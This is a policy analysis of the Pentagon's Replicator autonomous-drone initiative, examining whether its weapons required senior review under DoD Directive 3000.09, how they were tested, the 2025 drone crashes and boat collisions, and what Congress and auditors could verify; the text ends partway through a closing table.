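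The Army might invoke the exception for fire-and-forget missiles, but it applies only if the seeker is likely to find nothing but the chosen targets. That condition gets harder to meet the longer a drone loses sight of a moving target. A marked tank moving at 30 kilometers an hour can travel half a kilometer in one minute, so a drone that lost sight of it for that long would have to search up to 0.8 square kilometers. After 20 minutes, the tank could be anywhere within 314 square kilometers. A brief search for a marked tank might fit the exception if no similar tanks were nearby. A search that begins before anyone has marked a tank cannot fit it, because there is no chosen target to find.

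Nothing else in the flow chart exempts the Plover from senior review. No earlier senior approval covers it, since the Army bought it as an exempt weapon. The Army also can't call it semi-autonomous by arguing that search mode is only a backup, because even a rarely used autonomous mode ends that exemption.

The exemptions for defensive weapons require an operator who can intervene and stop an attack, but the update is for moments when no operator can reach the drone. That alone may not rule out an exemption, because Breaking Defense interprets the one for networked defenses as letting a remote weapon keep firing after its network fails. But the Plover also has the wrong purpose, since it flies out to destroy tanks rather than intercepting an attack on a base or a crewed vehicle.

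Treating the Plover as defending other drones from the tanks' machine guns, much as Kallenborn imagined with his armed robot dog, would exempt almost any attack drone that flew with another. The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force doesn't apply either, because the Plover has a warhead.

The Army must therefore submit the updated Plover for senior review, even though the update adds no hardware. A battalion could lawfully have held 500 Plovers for a year without senior approval, but three top officials would have to approve the update before the battalion loaded it for combat use.

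Someone still has to notice that the update has changed the weapon's category. Testers should identify "search after losing the link" as a new operating state, but the service is the first to judge whether that state makes the weapon autonomous.

The Army could avoid the review by having a jammed Plover fly back to where it last had a signal and wait for instructions. That would take time, and the Army would probably lose some drones. Hicks had promised that Replicator's systems would keep working without communications, so the designers of its munitions would have faced a similar choice. Nobody has reported that any of those munitions received an update like the Plover's.

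### Software that coordinates many drones

DIU wanted its coordination software to improve the "lethality and efficiency" of drone swarms, according to DefenseScoop. L3Harris (2024) describes its version as a command-and-control system that can operate aircraft, ground vehicles and boats together. Anduril says its Lattice software would also coordinate the machines where communications and satellite navigation do not work (ASDNews, *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems*, 2024).

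Software that only assigns flight paths is not a weapon, but DIU meant to connect it to weapons. Albon (2024) reported in *Pentagon's Replicator effort will focus on software next* that Captain Alex Campbell, the head of DIU's naval portfolio, wanted to connect multiple platforms to deliver "kinetic effects," meaning physical force such as an explosion.

Whether such a combination needs the senior review depends on whether a person selects the target. If a scout drone finds a tank, the software shows it to an operator, and the operator orders a strike, the combination is semi-autonomous, even if the software then chooses the nearest munition and the moment to fire. If the software instead assigns a munition to the tank without an operator's order, the combination is autonomous, because no person selected the target. The munition works the same way in both cases and receives its target from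 outside, so an official who examined only the munition would miss the difference.

A single operator controlling many drones might also struggle to choose each target. If 100 drones each find one possible target within ten minutes, the operator has an average of six seconds to judge each one. The operator could approve a specific group, such as one tank formation, and keep the swarm semi-autonomous. This would be much harder with vehicles scattered across a wide area.

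The directive relies on the Pentagon's general military dictionary to define "weapon system," and Just Security warns that rules written for individual weapons could be hard to apply to networks of connected machines. Senator Joni Ernst similarly said at a May 2026 hearing that the military was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate," according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026).

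None of this shows that Replicator's software needed the senior review before the deadline. Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024) reported that the three companies would produce prototypes, and the Pentagon can experiment with prototypes without senior approval. The companies' descriptions do not specify whether an operator must approve each target. The question would become pressing once a unit could use the software to direct armed drones in combat.

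### Replicator 2's defenses against drones

Most of the systems suited to Replicator 2 probably would not need the senior review, even if they chose their own targets. Replicator 2 focuses on countering small drones, according to Federal News Network's *DoD adds new drones, software enablers under Replicator*, and small drones count as materiel. A gun or interceptor that protects a staffed base from sudden or massed drone attacks is exempt if an operator supervises it, even from elsewhere on the network. A jammer that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against drones is exempt even without a supervisor.

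A weapon that also searched for the people launching the drones would need the review, and so would a gun that no operator could stop. Austin's memo also covered concentrations of troops, and soldiers camped in a field may not count as an "installation with personnel." An exempt defensive weapon can still do harm. Breaking Defense points out that Patriot missile launchers fired in error in 2003.

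### What officials have disclosed about reviews

The Pentagon's clearest public statement on actual reviews came in March 2019, more than four years before Replicator, when a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." The outlet noted that this could mean either that no weapon had met the conditions for review or that one had met them and received a waiver. A Congressional Research Service report from the same year, cited in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), also found no weapon known to have gone through the process.

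By 2023 the Pentagon had stopped giving such answers. On 30 January, five days after the new directive took effect, officials told groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that they could not comment on specific weapons. That summer, Horowitz said "lots of conversations" were going on about different systems but would not name any, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

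In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI, whom DefenseScoop did not name, said, "We have started that [3000.09] process." The expert added that the subject was "not unclassified" and that officials were applying the new version's rigor.

A spokesperson told DefenseScoop in September that the Pentagon was always checking which reviews potential systems required, but could not discuss the process for any particular weapon. When the outlet later asked again, the spokesperson had nothing to add about weapons that had completed or were undergoing the review, and gave no explicit reason. In November a spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

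DIU's Aditi Kumar made the only substantial public comment on Replicator itself in February 2024. DefenseScoop reported her saying that her team would bring in the policy office "if DOD Directive 3000.09 kicks in and applies." She must have meant the senior review, because the directive's other duties apply to every guided weapon on the public list. Hicks had approved the first group of systems two months earlier, so Kumar's wording suggests that officials did not assume all of those systems would need the review, though she may have been avoiding a classified subject.

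In December 2024, after the second tranche, DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) reported that officials were still not revealing which weapons had gone through the review process, as Congress prepared to demand annual lists of approvals and waivers. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing, or had developed, lethal autonomous weapons. As of July 2026, Just Security had found no reports that American forces had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no direct denial from the Pentagon.

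### No review needed, secret reviews or waivers

The evidence fits three explanations. Replicator's weapons may not have needed the senior review, they may have gone through it in secret, or Hicks may have waived it.

The best explanation is that the weapons the Pentagon has named needed no review. The case is strong for the Switchblade, because the operator chose the target in the versions that Just Security describes. It is only moderate for the Altius, because it could apparently do more and the Marine Corps has not published its plans. This explanation would also account for Kumar's "if" without assuming that she was hiding anything.

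The refusals to comment are poor evidence of secret reviews. If spokespeople refuse to discuss any weapon, they will give the same answer whether or not a review took place. The change from a clear "no weapon" in 2019 to a refusal to comment in January 2023 is slightly better evidence, since a first review in between would explain it. But Allen wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organization had tried to meet the review's requirements, which leaves little time for a review before January 2023. A new policy on what spokespeople may disclose would explain the change just as well.

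The anonymous expert's remark in August 2023 is the best evidence that secret reviews took place somewhere in the Pentagon, but "started that process" could mean setting up the new working group rather than reviewing a weapon. The remark also came about four months before Hicks approved Replicator's first systems. A weapon already under review could have joined the program later, but nothing in the remark connects any such review to Replicator.

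There is no public evidence of a waiver. Hicks had the power to grant one, and Replicator's deadline gave her a motive, but a weapon that was already exempt would not have needed one. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no waiver was granted, because the Pentagon had no specific duty to notify Congress of waivers during Replicator's two years. The later law, whose text the Emerging Technology Observatory has collected, requires the Pentagon to report a waiver within 30 days and to identify the weapon, the reason and the expected duration.

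The classified long-range strike weapons remain the main uncertainty. They would not have needed review if they attacked only fixed targets that operators chose before launch. If any searched for its own targets, a secret review seems somewhat more likely than a waiver, because officials described an active review process and nobody has mentioned a waiver.

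## How the systems were tested before delivery

The directive requires realistic testing for every armed system, including those exempt from the senior review. Testing is therefore better evidence than the number of senior reviews of whether the program sacrificed assurance for speed, since even a perfectly careful program might have needed no reviews. Most of the public evidence comes from journalists, who reported a series of crashes, stalls and collisions in 2025. The incidents involved companies and models that Replicator had chosen, but nobody has confirmed that the program paid for any of the machines.

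### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing checks whether a system does what its designers specified. Engineers usually run it, often with the manufacturer, and they try to change one condition at a time so they can trace a fault to its cause. For the invented Plover, they might measure how far away the camera can recognize a tank, or test whether the motor starts at 20 degrees below zero.

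Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can do their job with the system in conditions close to combat. A platoon with a week's training might launch Plovers in the rain while an opposing force jams the radio link and civilian trucks drive among the tanks. A drone that passed every developmental test could still fail an operational test, perhaps because its battery runs down while the platoon waits for orders.

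DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the aim of testing as finding where a weapon works well and where it doesn't, so that the Pentagon can fix faults before troops depend on it. The office judges whether a unit can carry out its mission with the weapon, whether the weapon is reliable and safe enough to keep in use, how well it survives attack, and how lethal it is.

Large, slow programs often do badly by these standards. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E found the testing adequate for only 16 of the 26 systems whose tests it assessed. Where it had enough data to judge, it rated 4 of 11 systems effective and 3 of 13 suitable for use. Most were conventional projects such as fighter upgrades and missile-defense sensors, so a failed test doesn't prove that a program was rushed. But DOT&E's reasons for calling tests inadequate included a lack of operational testing before early fielding and test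 models that differed from the ones troops received. A program with a two-year deadline could easily have both problems.

### Why learning and cooperation are hard to test

Engineers can read the rules that conventional guidance software follows, so testers can concentrate on cases near the limit of each rule. Software that has learned to recognize tanks from thousands of pictures has no such rules to read. Testers have to try it in many conditions to find out whether, for example, it will miss a tank with mud on its turret or mistake a truck under a tarpaulin for a tank. If engineers then retrain the software to correct one mistake, its other answers may change too, which makes the earlier results less reliable. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* argues that the Pentagon can now field software faster than it can objectively assess it.

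Drones that cooperate are harder to test because each added drone multiplies the number of possible situations. Suppose each drone either has a radio link or has lost it, and either sees a target or doesn't. One drone can then be in four situations, two drones can be in 16 combinations, and every added drone multiplies the total by four.

| Drones in the group | Pairs that could interfere with each other | Combinations of situations |
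|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 435 | About 1.15 quintillion |

At ten minutes per combination, testing a group of ten drones would take about 20 years of continuous flying. The table also leaves out the weather, the enemy and the order in which the links fail. Kumar's remark that the difficulty jumps beyond about 30 systems is plausible.

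If ten drones are interchangeable, testers only need to consider how many are in each situation, which reduces the million combinations to 286. But drones in a real group may not be interchangeable, because the one that loses its link may be relaying messages for the others. Testers can also choose a few dozen flights that together cover every combination of situations for any two of the ten drones. These flights should expose a fault that depends on two drones, but could miss one that depends on three.

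DOT&E recommends statistical planning of this kind, along with simulations that testers have checked against physical trials. Its *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for ranges where several uncrewed systems can operate together safely, with instruments and their own radio frequencies, and for credible simulated ranges for autonomous systems. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported in January 2025, two months after DIU awarded its contracts for coordination software, that the Pentagon's testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies, including AI. Thorough testing of the swarms by August would therefore have been difficult even if the program had made it a priority.

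### Exercises as tests

Replicator tried to save time by choosing systems for which the makers and services already had some test results. Scheduled exercises would serve as further trials, as Kumar had explained, and the results would inform the plans for using the drones.

An exercise offers things a test range may lack, such as ordinary soldiers, bad weather and other units' radio traffic. The Army's 10th Mountain Division, for example, said that the Ghost X scout drone had performed strongly in cold, heat and high altitude, but that units wanted better power management in extreme cold. A laboratory can measure a battery at low temperatures, but only a unit in the field can report whether the drone lasts long enough to be useful.

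Combining tests in this way is not necessarily a way to avoid scrutiny. GAO, the congressional audit agency, has recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in its buying strategies, test in repeated cycles and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. DOT&E also wants to integrate manufacturers', developmental and operational tests more closely so that troops receive systems sooner.

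A commander runs an exercise mainly to train a unit, and can't stop it to fly one drone 20 times while varying a single condition. Safety rules may also prohibit live warheads or heavy jamming near the troops. If the drone has no recording instruments, the staff may know that it crashed but not why. Replicator's team also struggled to gather the test data that did exist.

### The failures of 2025

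Reuters and The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) brought most of the failures to wide public attention.

| Date in 2025 | System | What happened | Was it bought under Replicator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Ghost X scout drone | It spun out of control and crashed near soldiers in Germany | Replicator chose the model, but the source of this drone's funding is not public |
| May | Boats running Anduril's Lattice software | More than a dozen stopped during a Navy exercise off California | Unconfirmed; Anduril also had a Replicator software contract |
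| 23 June | Boat reportedly built by BlackSea | Its engine started under tow, and it capsized the support boat | Unconfirmed |
| July | Boats built by BlackSea and Saronic | One ran over the other, which had stalled | Unconfirmed |
| November | Two Altius drones | Both crashed in Air Force tests | Replicator chose the Altius-600 for the Marine Corps, but no link to these drones is public |

#### Boats that stopped, accelerated and collided

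In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats began rejecting their inputs and idling, according to the Journal excerpt in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at 9 a.m. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that engineers later fixed a software fault and that testing resumed, according to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company argued that large events combining many firms' systems are the right place for such problems to appear.

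In the June accident, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone boat accelerated past it and overturned it. Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain from the water, and he or she declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reported the Navy's preliminary finding that an "inadvertent command" had switched on the drone boat's engine. The Navy paused the activity and added safety procedures, but didn't answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had caused the command. It also declined to confirm the drone boat's model, though Reuters later identified the vessel as BlackSea's.

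A few weeks later, in a Navy test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best drone boats, one stalled. While officials tried to fix its software, another boat struck its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had together caused both the June and July accidents. Communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software that other companies supplied. Each product might have worked in its maker's own tests, so engineers can easily miss such a fault until they put the parts together.

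The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. A Pentagon spokesperson described the trials as part of a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry." After the collision, DIU indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the boats. Toby Magsig, who oversees the company's autonomy software, said L3Harris "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Navy office that bought the boats came under review after a series of setbacks.

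Eight months before the collision, DIU had hired L3Harris to write coordination software for Replicator. The paused contract may be that one, though neither DIU nor the company has confirmed it. It is also unclear whether the boats were part of Replicator, because its first tranche included uncrewed boats that the Pentagon didn't name. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Chief of Naval Operations Adm. Jim Kilby Visits BlackSea Technologies* (2025) links BlackSea's boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, to the Navy's own program for small uncrewed vessels. Replicator worked through existing programs, so that link doesn't rule out a connection.

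The Navy began taking boats before these trials. According to DefenseScoop, a squadron received its first four reconnaissance craft in February 2024. That was 17 months before the collision. One of the boats in the collision video carried the identification GARC-096. By August 2025, BlackSea was building dozens of boats a month, and the Navy had committed at least $160 million to the company.

#### The Ghost X and the Altius

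Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* verified that the video of the January crash came from an Army exercise at Hohenfels, Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed, and reported that soldiers then flew the Ghost X successfully in the exercise. A spokesperson for the 10th Mountain Division said that hard landings and system failures can happen when units experiment with new technology. Anduril said that one of the division's brigades flew nearly 400 sorties with the drone and was far more effective against the opposing force than units without it, but didn't explain how it measured this.

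The Ghost X also shows how choosing a mature design can help, because combat had already exposed a weakness that American exercises might have missed. Anduril sent about 40 earlier Ghosts to Ukraine, where they struggled against Russian jamming. After complaints from the front, the company redesigned the drone and delivered the Ghost X to Ukraine in December 2023, almost a year before the Pentagon named it as a Replicator system.

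The Altius has a more troubling record. In November 2025, an Air Force aircraft released one over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether it could fly and conduct surveillance, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second spiraled down in another test. Anduril called these "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments. Reuters couldn't determine how many other flights had failed, so these figures don't give a failure rate. Anduril also said its engineers had found and repaired a dangerous recoil in an Altius launch tube within two days, but that repair doesn't explain why the two drones fell after launch.

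Both crashes came after Replicator's deadline, so they can't show what testers knew before delivery. The Altius's use in Ukraine is more relevant. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* recounts that soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, found that the munitions crashed and missed their targets. The soldiers reportedly stopped using them in 2024, the same year the Pentagon announced the Altius-600 for Replicator. The Pentagon may have known about the complaints and bought an improved version, or it may have chosen the drone before the SBU stopped using it. But Britain's defense ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with Altius drones it had recently received.

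### What the independent testers covered

None of the 28 system evaluations that DOT&E published in fiscal 2025 covers a small drone, a drone boat or a loitering munition. The closest is a report on the Navy's MQ-4C Triton, a large uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft. DOT&E says it worked with developers of autonomous boats and other new technologies in fiscal 2024 to develop test methods, but that is different from evaluating a particular boat.

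The law requires DOT&E to oversee programs above a certain cost and others that the Secretary of Defense designates as major. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* explains that the office may choose to add more. Replicator had no program to put on DOT&E's oversight list, and it divided its money among many purchases by different services. A billion-dollar effort could therefore consist largely of purchases too small to require DOT&E's oversight.

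DOT&E's list of 30 September 2025 includes the Navy's "Small Unmanned Surface Vehicle", the program connected with BlackSea's boat. It has no entry under the names of the Ghost X, the C-100, the Switchblade or the Army program that buys the Switchblade. The office could have added them, since its criteria also cover munitions that provide a critical capability and programs of strong interest to Congress or the Pentagon.

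Congress had asked for a pilot program to set up a testing cell inside DIU, but DOT&E was still commenting on DIU's draft report about the program in April 2025, four months before Replicator's deadline. This left the service that wanted a system largely responsible for judging whether it had passed. The services have their own professional testers, so the tests may have been good, but no published outside assessment confirmed it. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) is classified.

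### Whether cheap systems need less testing

The first argument for lighter testing is that a scout drone crash destroys only the drone, while a crewed aircraft crash may kill people and cost the Pentagon tens of millions of dollars. Troops can therefore discover some faults themselves instead of waiting for testers to find them all. According to Chomsky, Anduril made a similar argument when it endorsed the view that equipment that is 85 percent right and arrives now helps troops far more than flawless equipment that arrives too late.

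A related defense is that engineers learn from failure. Hart writes in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build* that it is better for a weapon to explode on the test range than on the battlefield. Hart isn't a neutral observer, having written a book with the technology chief of Palantir, another defense software company. The point is still sound, but it supports more testing, because testers can afford to crash more drones if they are cheap.

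Lighter testing is reasonable for faults that result only in the loss of the drone. If one Plover in ten falls into an empty field on the way to its target, a commander who needs ten to arrive can launch 12. But if one in 100 attacks the wrong vehicle, buying and launching more of them leads to more mistaken attacks. At that error rate, an army that fires 20 expensive missiles has about an 18 percent chance of at least one mistaken attack, while an army that fires 5,000 Plovers should expect 50 mistaken attacks.

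Testers would need 299 independent flights without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the true mistake rate is below one in 100. At the Army's budgeted price of about $231,000 for a Switchblade round with its share of the control equipment, 299 rounds would cost about $69 million. Testers could do much of this work more cheaply by leaving out the warhead and recovering the drone, or by flying its camera and software on another aircraft. Even so, the cost helps explain why a service buying only a few hundred rounds might settle for less certainty.

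The argument from low cost also assumes that machines are lost one at a time. In May, more than a dozen boats stopped at the same time. A force spread over many machines is hard for an enemy to destroy, but a fault in their shared software could disable them all at once.

Reuters put the price of the American boats at up to a few million dollars each, compared with about $250,000 for the mostly remote-controlled boats that Ukraine uses. Uncrewed boats can also endanger people nearby, as happened with the captain of the support boat.

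### Testing skipped, or testing at work

The failures alone are weak evidence that anyone skipped testing. Each happened while somebody was operating the system in a trial or exercise, and in several cases the operators or engineers changed something afterward. DIU's decision to pause the L3Harris contract is the clearest sign that a bad result had consequences. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that Anduril told critics its reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. That is plausible, but outsiders would need the total number of failures to check it.

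The Navy had boats in a squadron and more coming off the production line before the 2025 trials exposed trouble with basic control. The Ghost X crashed near soldiers two months after the Pentagon announced its selection. This order of events fits the complaint from the Journal's earlier sources that DIU tested too little before it bought. Hicks had maintained that Replicator saved time on paperwork and did not rush production ahead of a finished design. That would be hard to reconcile with the Navy's boats if Replicator paid for them.

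On this evidence, Replicator probably tested its systems, but it seems to have left an important part of the testing until after the decision to buy. That is easier to defend for scouts than for weapons. Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and couldn't do. A unit can learn this way with an unarmed boat at little risk to bystanders if it keeps other vessels clear.

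The five incidents also do not establish a breach of the directive, which does not cover unarmed systems. The Ghost X is a scout, BlackSea's craft is named for reconnaissance, and the first Altius at Eglin was on a surveillance test. None of the accounts concerns whether a weapon chose or kept the right target. The Switchblade's guidance system must keep tracking the operator's chosen vehicle after jamming cuts the link. A tendency to drift to another vehicle would show up only in trials with both jamming and traffic, and the Pentagon has not released results from such trials of Replicator's munitions.

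## What Congress, auditors and the public could check

To judge whether Replicator's weapons went through proper checks, an outsider would need to know which weapons the program bought, how many, how troops planned to use them and who had approved them. The Pentagon disclosed only part of this information, and it also withheld its test results.

### What the Pentagon disclosed, and what secrecy protects

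The Pentagon said it released so little because of operational security, which means denying an enemy information that would help it prepare, according to the Congressional Research Service. This justifies withholding some facts more than others.

| Subject | What became public | Does operational security justify withholding the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | A handful of products and the seven software suppliers | Yes, for weapons that China does not know about |
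| Concepts of use | General roles, such as scouting and strike | Yes |
| Quantities | The goal of "multiple thousands" and a former official's count of hundreds | Yes for numbers by type and place, less so for an old total |
| Test results | Some accidents, mostly through journalists | Yes for weaknesses, but not for who judged the tests |
| Review decisions | The rules, but no outcomes | Partly for named weapons, hardly at all for yearly totals |

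DIU's Aditi Kumar warned that the Pentagon might never reveal some of the Replicator systems, Defense Daily reported in *DIU Official Says Replicator Timeline Remains On Track*. The Pentagon did not respond when The Washington Times (2025) asked for the total value of Replicator's contracts.

Secrecy about systems and plans has military value. If China learned that the Army kept 600 of the invented Plovers on one island, and which radio frequencies they used, it would know where to strike first, how many interceptors to bring and what to jam. Cheap drones may be especially vulnerable to such disclosures, because one good countermeasure could work against every copy of a model.

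But Replicator was also supposed to deter China, so China had to know about at least some of the weapons. Hicks said the Pentagon would reveal details "at a time and place and manner of our choosing." Selective disclosure is sensible for a deterrent, but it also let officials announce selections and first deliveries while withholding the number that would have shown whether they had met their goal.

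The case for keeping the total secret has weakened since the deadline. China would gain little from learning whether the Pentagon had received 700 systems or 900 by August 2025, because later deliveries have changed the figure. The Army had also publicly asked Congress for 294 Switchblade-type rounds in its fiscal 2026 budget. Neither a planned purchase nor a program-wide total reveals how many rounds are in the Pacific.

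The Pentagon has a better reason than its critics usually acknowledge for refusing to discuss the review of particular weapons. If officials confirmed that a named munition had passed the senior review, they would in effect confirm that its software could select targets. An enemy would then know that jamming the radio link might not stop it. Publishing one yearly total for all weapons would avoid most of this risk, and in 2019 the Pentagon's spokesperson was willing to say that the total was zero.

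Operational security justifies even less secrecy about the review procedure itself. An enemy could exploit the rate at which a drone loses its target under jamming, but would gain nothing from knowing whether an independent office or only the service buying the drone had judged that rate acceptable.

### What members of Congress could learn

Congress has members and staff cleared to receive classified information, so it should have had much better access than the public. Kumar said the Pentagon was briefing Congress on how it would fund and buy the chosen systems. In August 2024, as the first units began using the systems, Hicks was still asking lawmakers for "trust" in the program, according to Defense Daily.

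Some members of Congress found information about Replicator hard to get. The Congressional Research Service writes, without naming them, that they asked for more detail about the initiative's capabilities, systems and concepts of use, and that the Pentagon was reportedly providing briefings. The January 2026 edition of the report still included this passage, but the complaints may date from the program's first months because the service does not always update older text.

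Some members of Congress also knew more than others. According to Hicks and Sherman, Senate appropriators knew the program's true 2024 funding and let the public record understate it. Members outside the committees that handle defense might have known little beyond what newspapers reported.

The Congressional Research Service warned that a lack of information, whether classified or public, could raise doubts about how well the Pentagon had analyzed the program's capabilities and costs. Nobody had publicly established how many people the services would need to operate thousands of machines, or whether paying for Replicator would leave less for other Pacific priorities, such as long-range anti-ship missiles. Some observers wanted Congress to provide money not tied to a single year, but that would weaken the annual budget, which is Congress's main means of control.

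The service asked whether Replicator would follow the weapons directive, the Pentagon's AI strategy and an international declaration on responsible military AI that the United States had issued. It said Congress could require reports on Replicator by law or order an audit, and in January 2026 it still described both as options.

### The inspector general's classified evaluation

The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog that also reports to Congress, announced an evaluation of Replicator on 29 July 2024. Its objective, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2024), was to determine how effectively the services and DIU had selected systems to meet Indo-Pacific Command's operational needs. This was narrower than the comprehensive assessment DefenseScoop expected in *Pentagon IG moves to assess high-stakes Replicator initiative*.

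The objective was useful, but it was not about weapons review. Evaluators might have looked at test results to judge whether a system would work, but the objective did not require them to check whether anyone had classified the system correctly under the directive.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General issued the report on 2 September 2025, just after the delivery deadline. By then its title referred to "Replicator 1.1," the first tranche. The Pentagon announced the Altius-600, the named weapon whose classification is most uncertain, in the second tranche, so the evaluation probably left it out.

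The office has not released even a redacted version of the classified report, so its findings are unknown. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) says only that the evaluators made one recommendation. The office marks reports that still await a decision from officials on how to respond. It did not mark this one, so the Pentagon had apparently decided by 30 September. A single recommendation could mean that the evaluators found little wrong, or that they found one fundamental fault in how the Pentagon chose its systems.

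So little about the report was public that the Congressional Research Service still described the evaluation as "ongoing" in January 2026, four months after the inspector general had finished it. The service may simply have failed to update the sentence. But the same sentence suggested that Congress might review the evaluation's conclusions, and a member relying on it would not have known that there were already conclusions to request.

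Hicks and Sherman blamed Replicator's delays partly on late budgets. Another report by the DoD Office of Inspector General, a public audit of "continuing resolutions," the stopgap laws that keep agencies running when Congress has not passed a budget, found that they do delay military capabilities. But it also found that the Pentagon did not track their actual effects on its programs. It is plausible that late budgets delayed Replicator, but the Pentagon may have no figures showing how many systems they delayed.

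### What GAO examined

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does not appear to have published an audit of Replicator. The closest is GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), an audit of the office that ran Replicator. The auditors worked from May 2023 to February 2025, covering most of the program's life.

Auditors found that DIU could not tell whether it was making progress on its new mission, which was to meet the Pentagon's most critical needs. DIU had planned to set measurable goals by February 2024 but still had none in September 2024, when officials said they were focusing on carrying out the strategy and the budget. Replicator, which DIU ran, was in one respect easier to judge than DIU itself, because Hicks had given it a rough numerical target and a deadline.

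GAO was also able to check DIU's reputation for speed against its records. DIU aimed to award a prototype contract within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal. From fiscal 2016 through 2023, 85 percent of its awards took longer than 90 days, averaging about 172 days. There is no comparable independent finding on Replicator's deliveries and tests.

DIU's older goals measured how fast it awarded contracts and finished prototypes, how much money its military partners put in, how many new companies took part, and how many products went on to military users. None measured whether a product was safe or reliable once troops had it.

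The audit covered little of Replicator itself. GAO studied six DIU projects in detail but did not link any of them to the program. It left the steering group and working group that ran Replicator out of its assessment of how well innovation offices worked together, because they were beyond the audit's scope. On the competition for uncrewed boats, it reported only that DIU had made "an unspecified number" of awards by August 2024. It reported that DIU's research and development funding had risen from $185 million to $983 million in a year, with $589 million of that in a new account for fielding, but did not give Replicator's share.

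The way DIU buys also makes outside checks harder. DIU awards prototype contracts as "other transactions," which GAO describes as generally exempt from federal procurement regulations "and related oversight mechanisms." The directive's testing duties still apply, but a purchase can proceed with fewer of the routine checks that apply to an ordinary contract.

### Reporting duties already in law

Congress has written three reporting requirements on autonomous weapons into its annual defense law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). They are in the *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), the *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* and the *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. All three require reporting to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services committees and the defense appropriators of both chambers.

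| Defense law | What the Pentagon must provide | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | A briefing on any change to the directive and the reasons for it | 30 days after the change |
| Fiscal 2025 | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, exempted by waiver, begun to review or declined to approve | 31 December each year, from 2025 to 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026 | Written notice of each waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | 30 days after the waiver |

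The briefing requirement had no effect on Replicator, since the directive did not change before the deadline. The Pentagon also has to explain its action to Congress only afterward, so Congress cannot use the requirement as a veto.

The annual lists matter most. The first report must cover "all relevant time periods." The Secretary of Defense decides which periods are relevant, but on a natural reading they include Replicator's two years. If Hicks granted a waiver in 2024, the waiver and its date should appear in that report. The fiscal 2026 requirement to report waivers has no expiry date, unlike the requirement for annual lists.

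The fiscal 2026 law also expanded the annual report, which must now list any lethal autonomous weapon for which the Pentagon waived a legal review under the directive. This requirement partly makes up for a 2023 change that removed the directive's express ban on such waivers.

The lists still omit decisions that a weapon is exempt from the senior review, which were probably the decisions that mattered most for Replicator. If the Army decided that the Plover was semi-autonomous and therefore exempt, the Plover would appear on none of the lists, even if the Army was wrong. An exempt defensive weapon that selects its own targets would also be missing. Congress asked for a report on "approval and deployment," but it did not specify a list of deployments.

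Each report must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. DefenseScoop considered the rule that reports be unclassified notable for public transparency, but the law does not require anyone to publish them. The first report does not seem to be public. Almost three months after it was due, the Congressional Research Service described the reporting requirement but did not say whether the Pentagon had met it. The Pentagon may have sent the report to the committees on time, late or not at all. The second report is due on 31 December 2026.

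### Who could verify what

| Who | What they could check | What they could not check, or are not known to have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional defense committees | Budgets and whatever officials covered in closed briefings; approvals and waivers, if the 2025 report arrived | Whether the services were right to exempt particular weapons |
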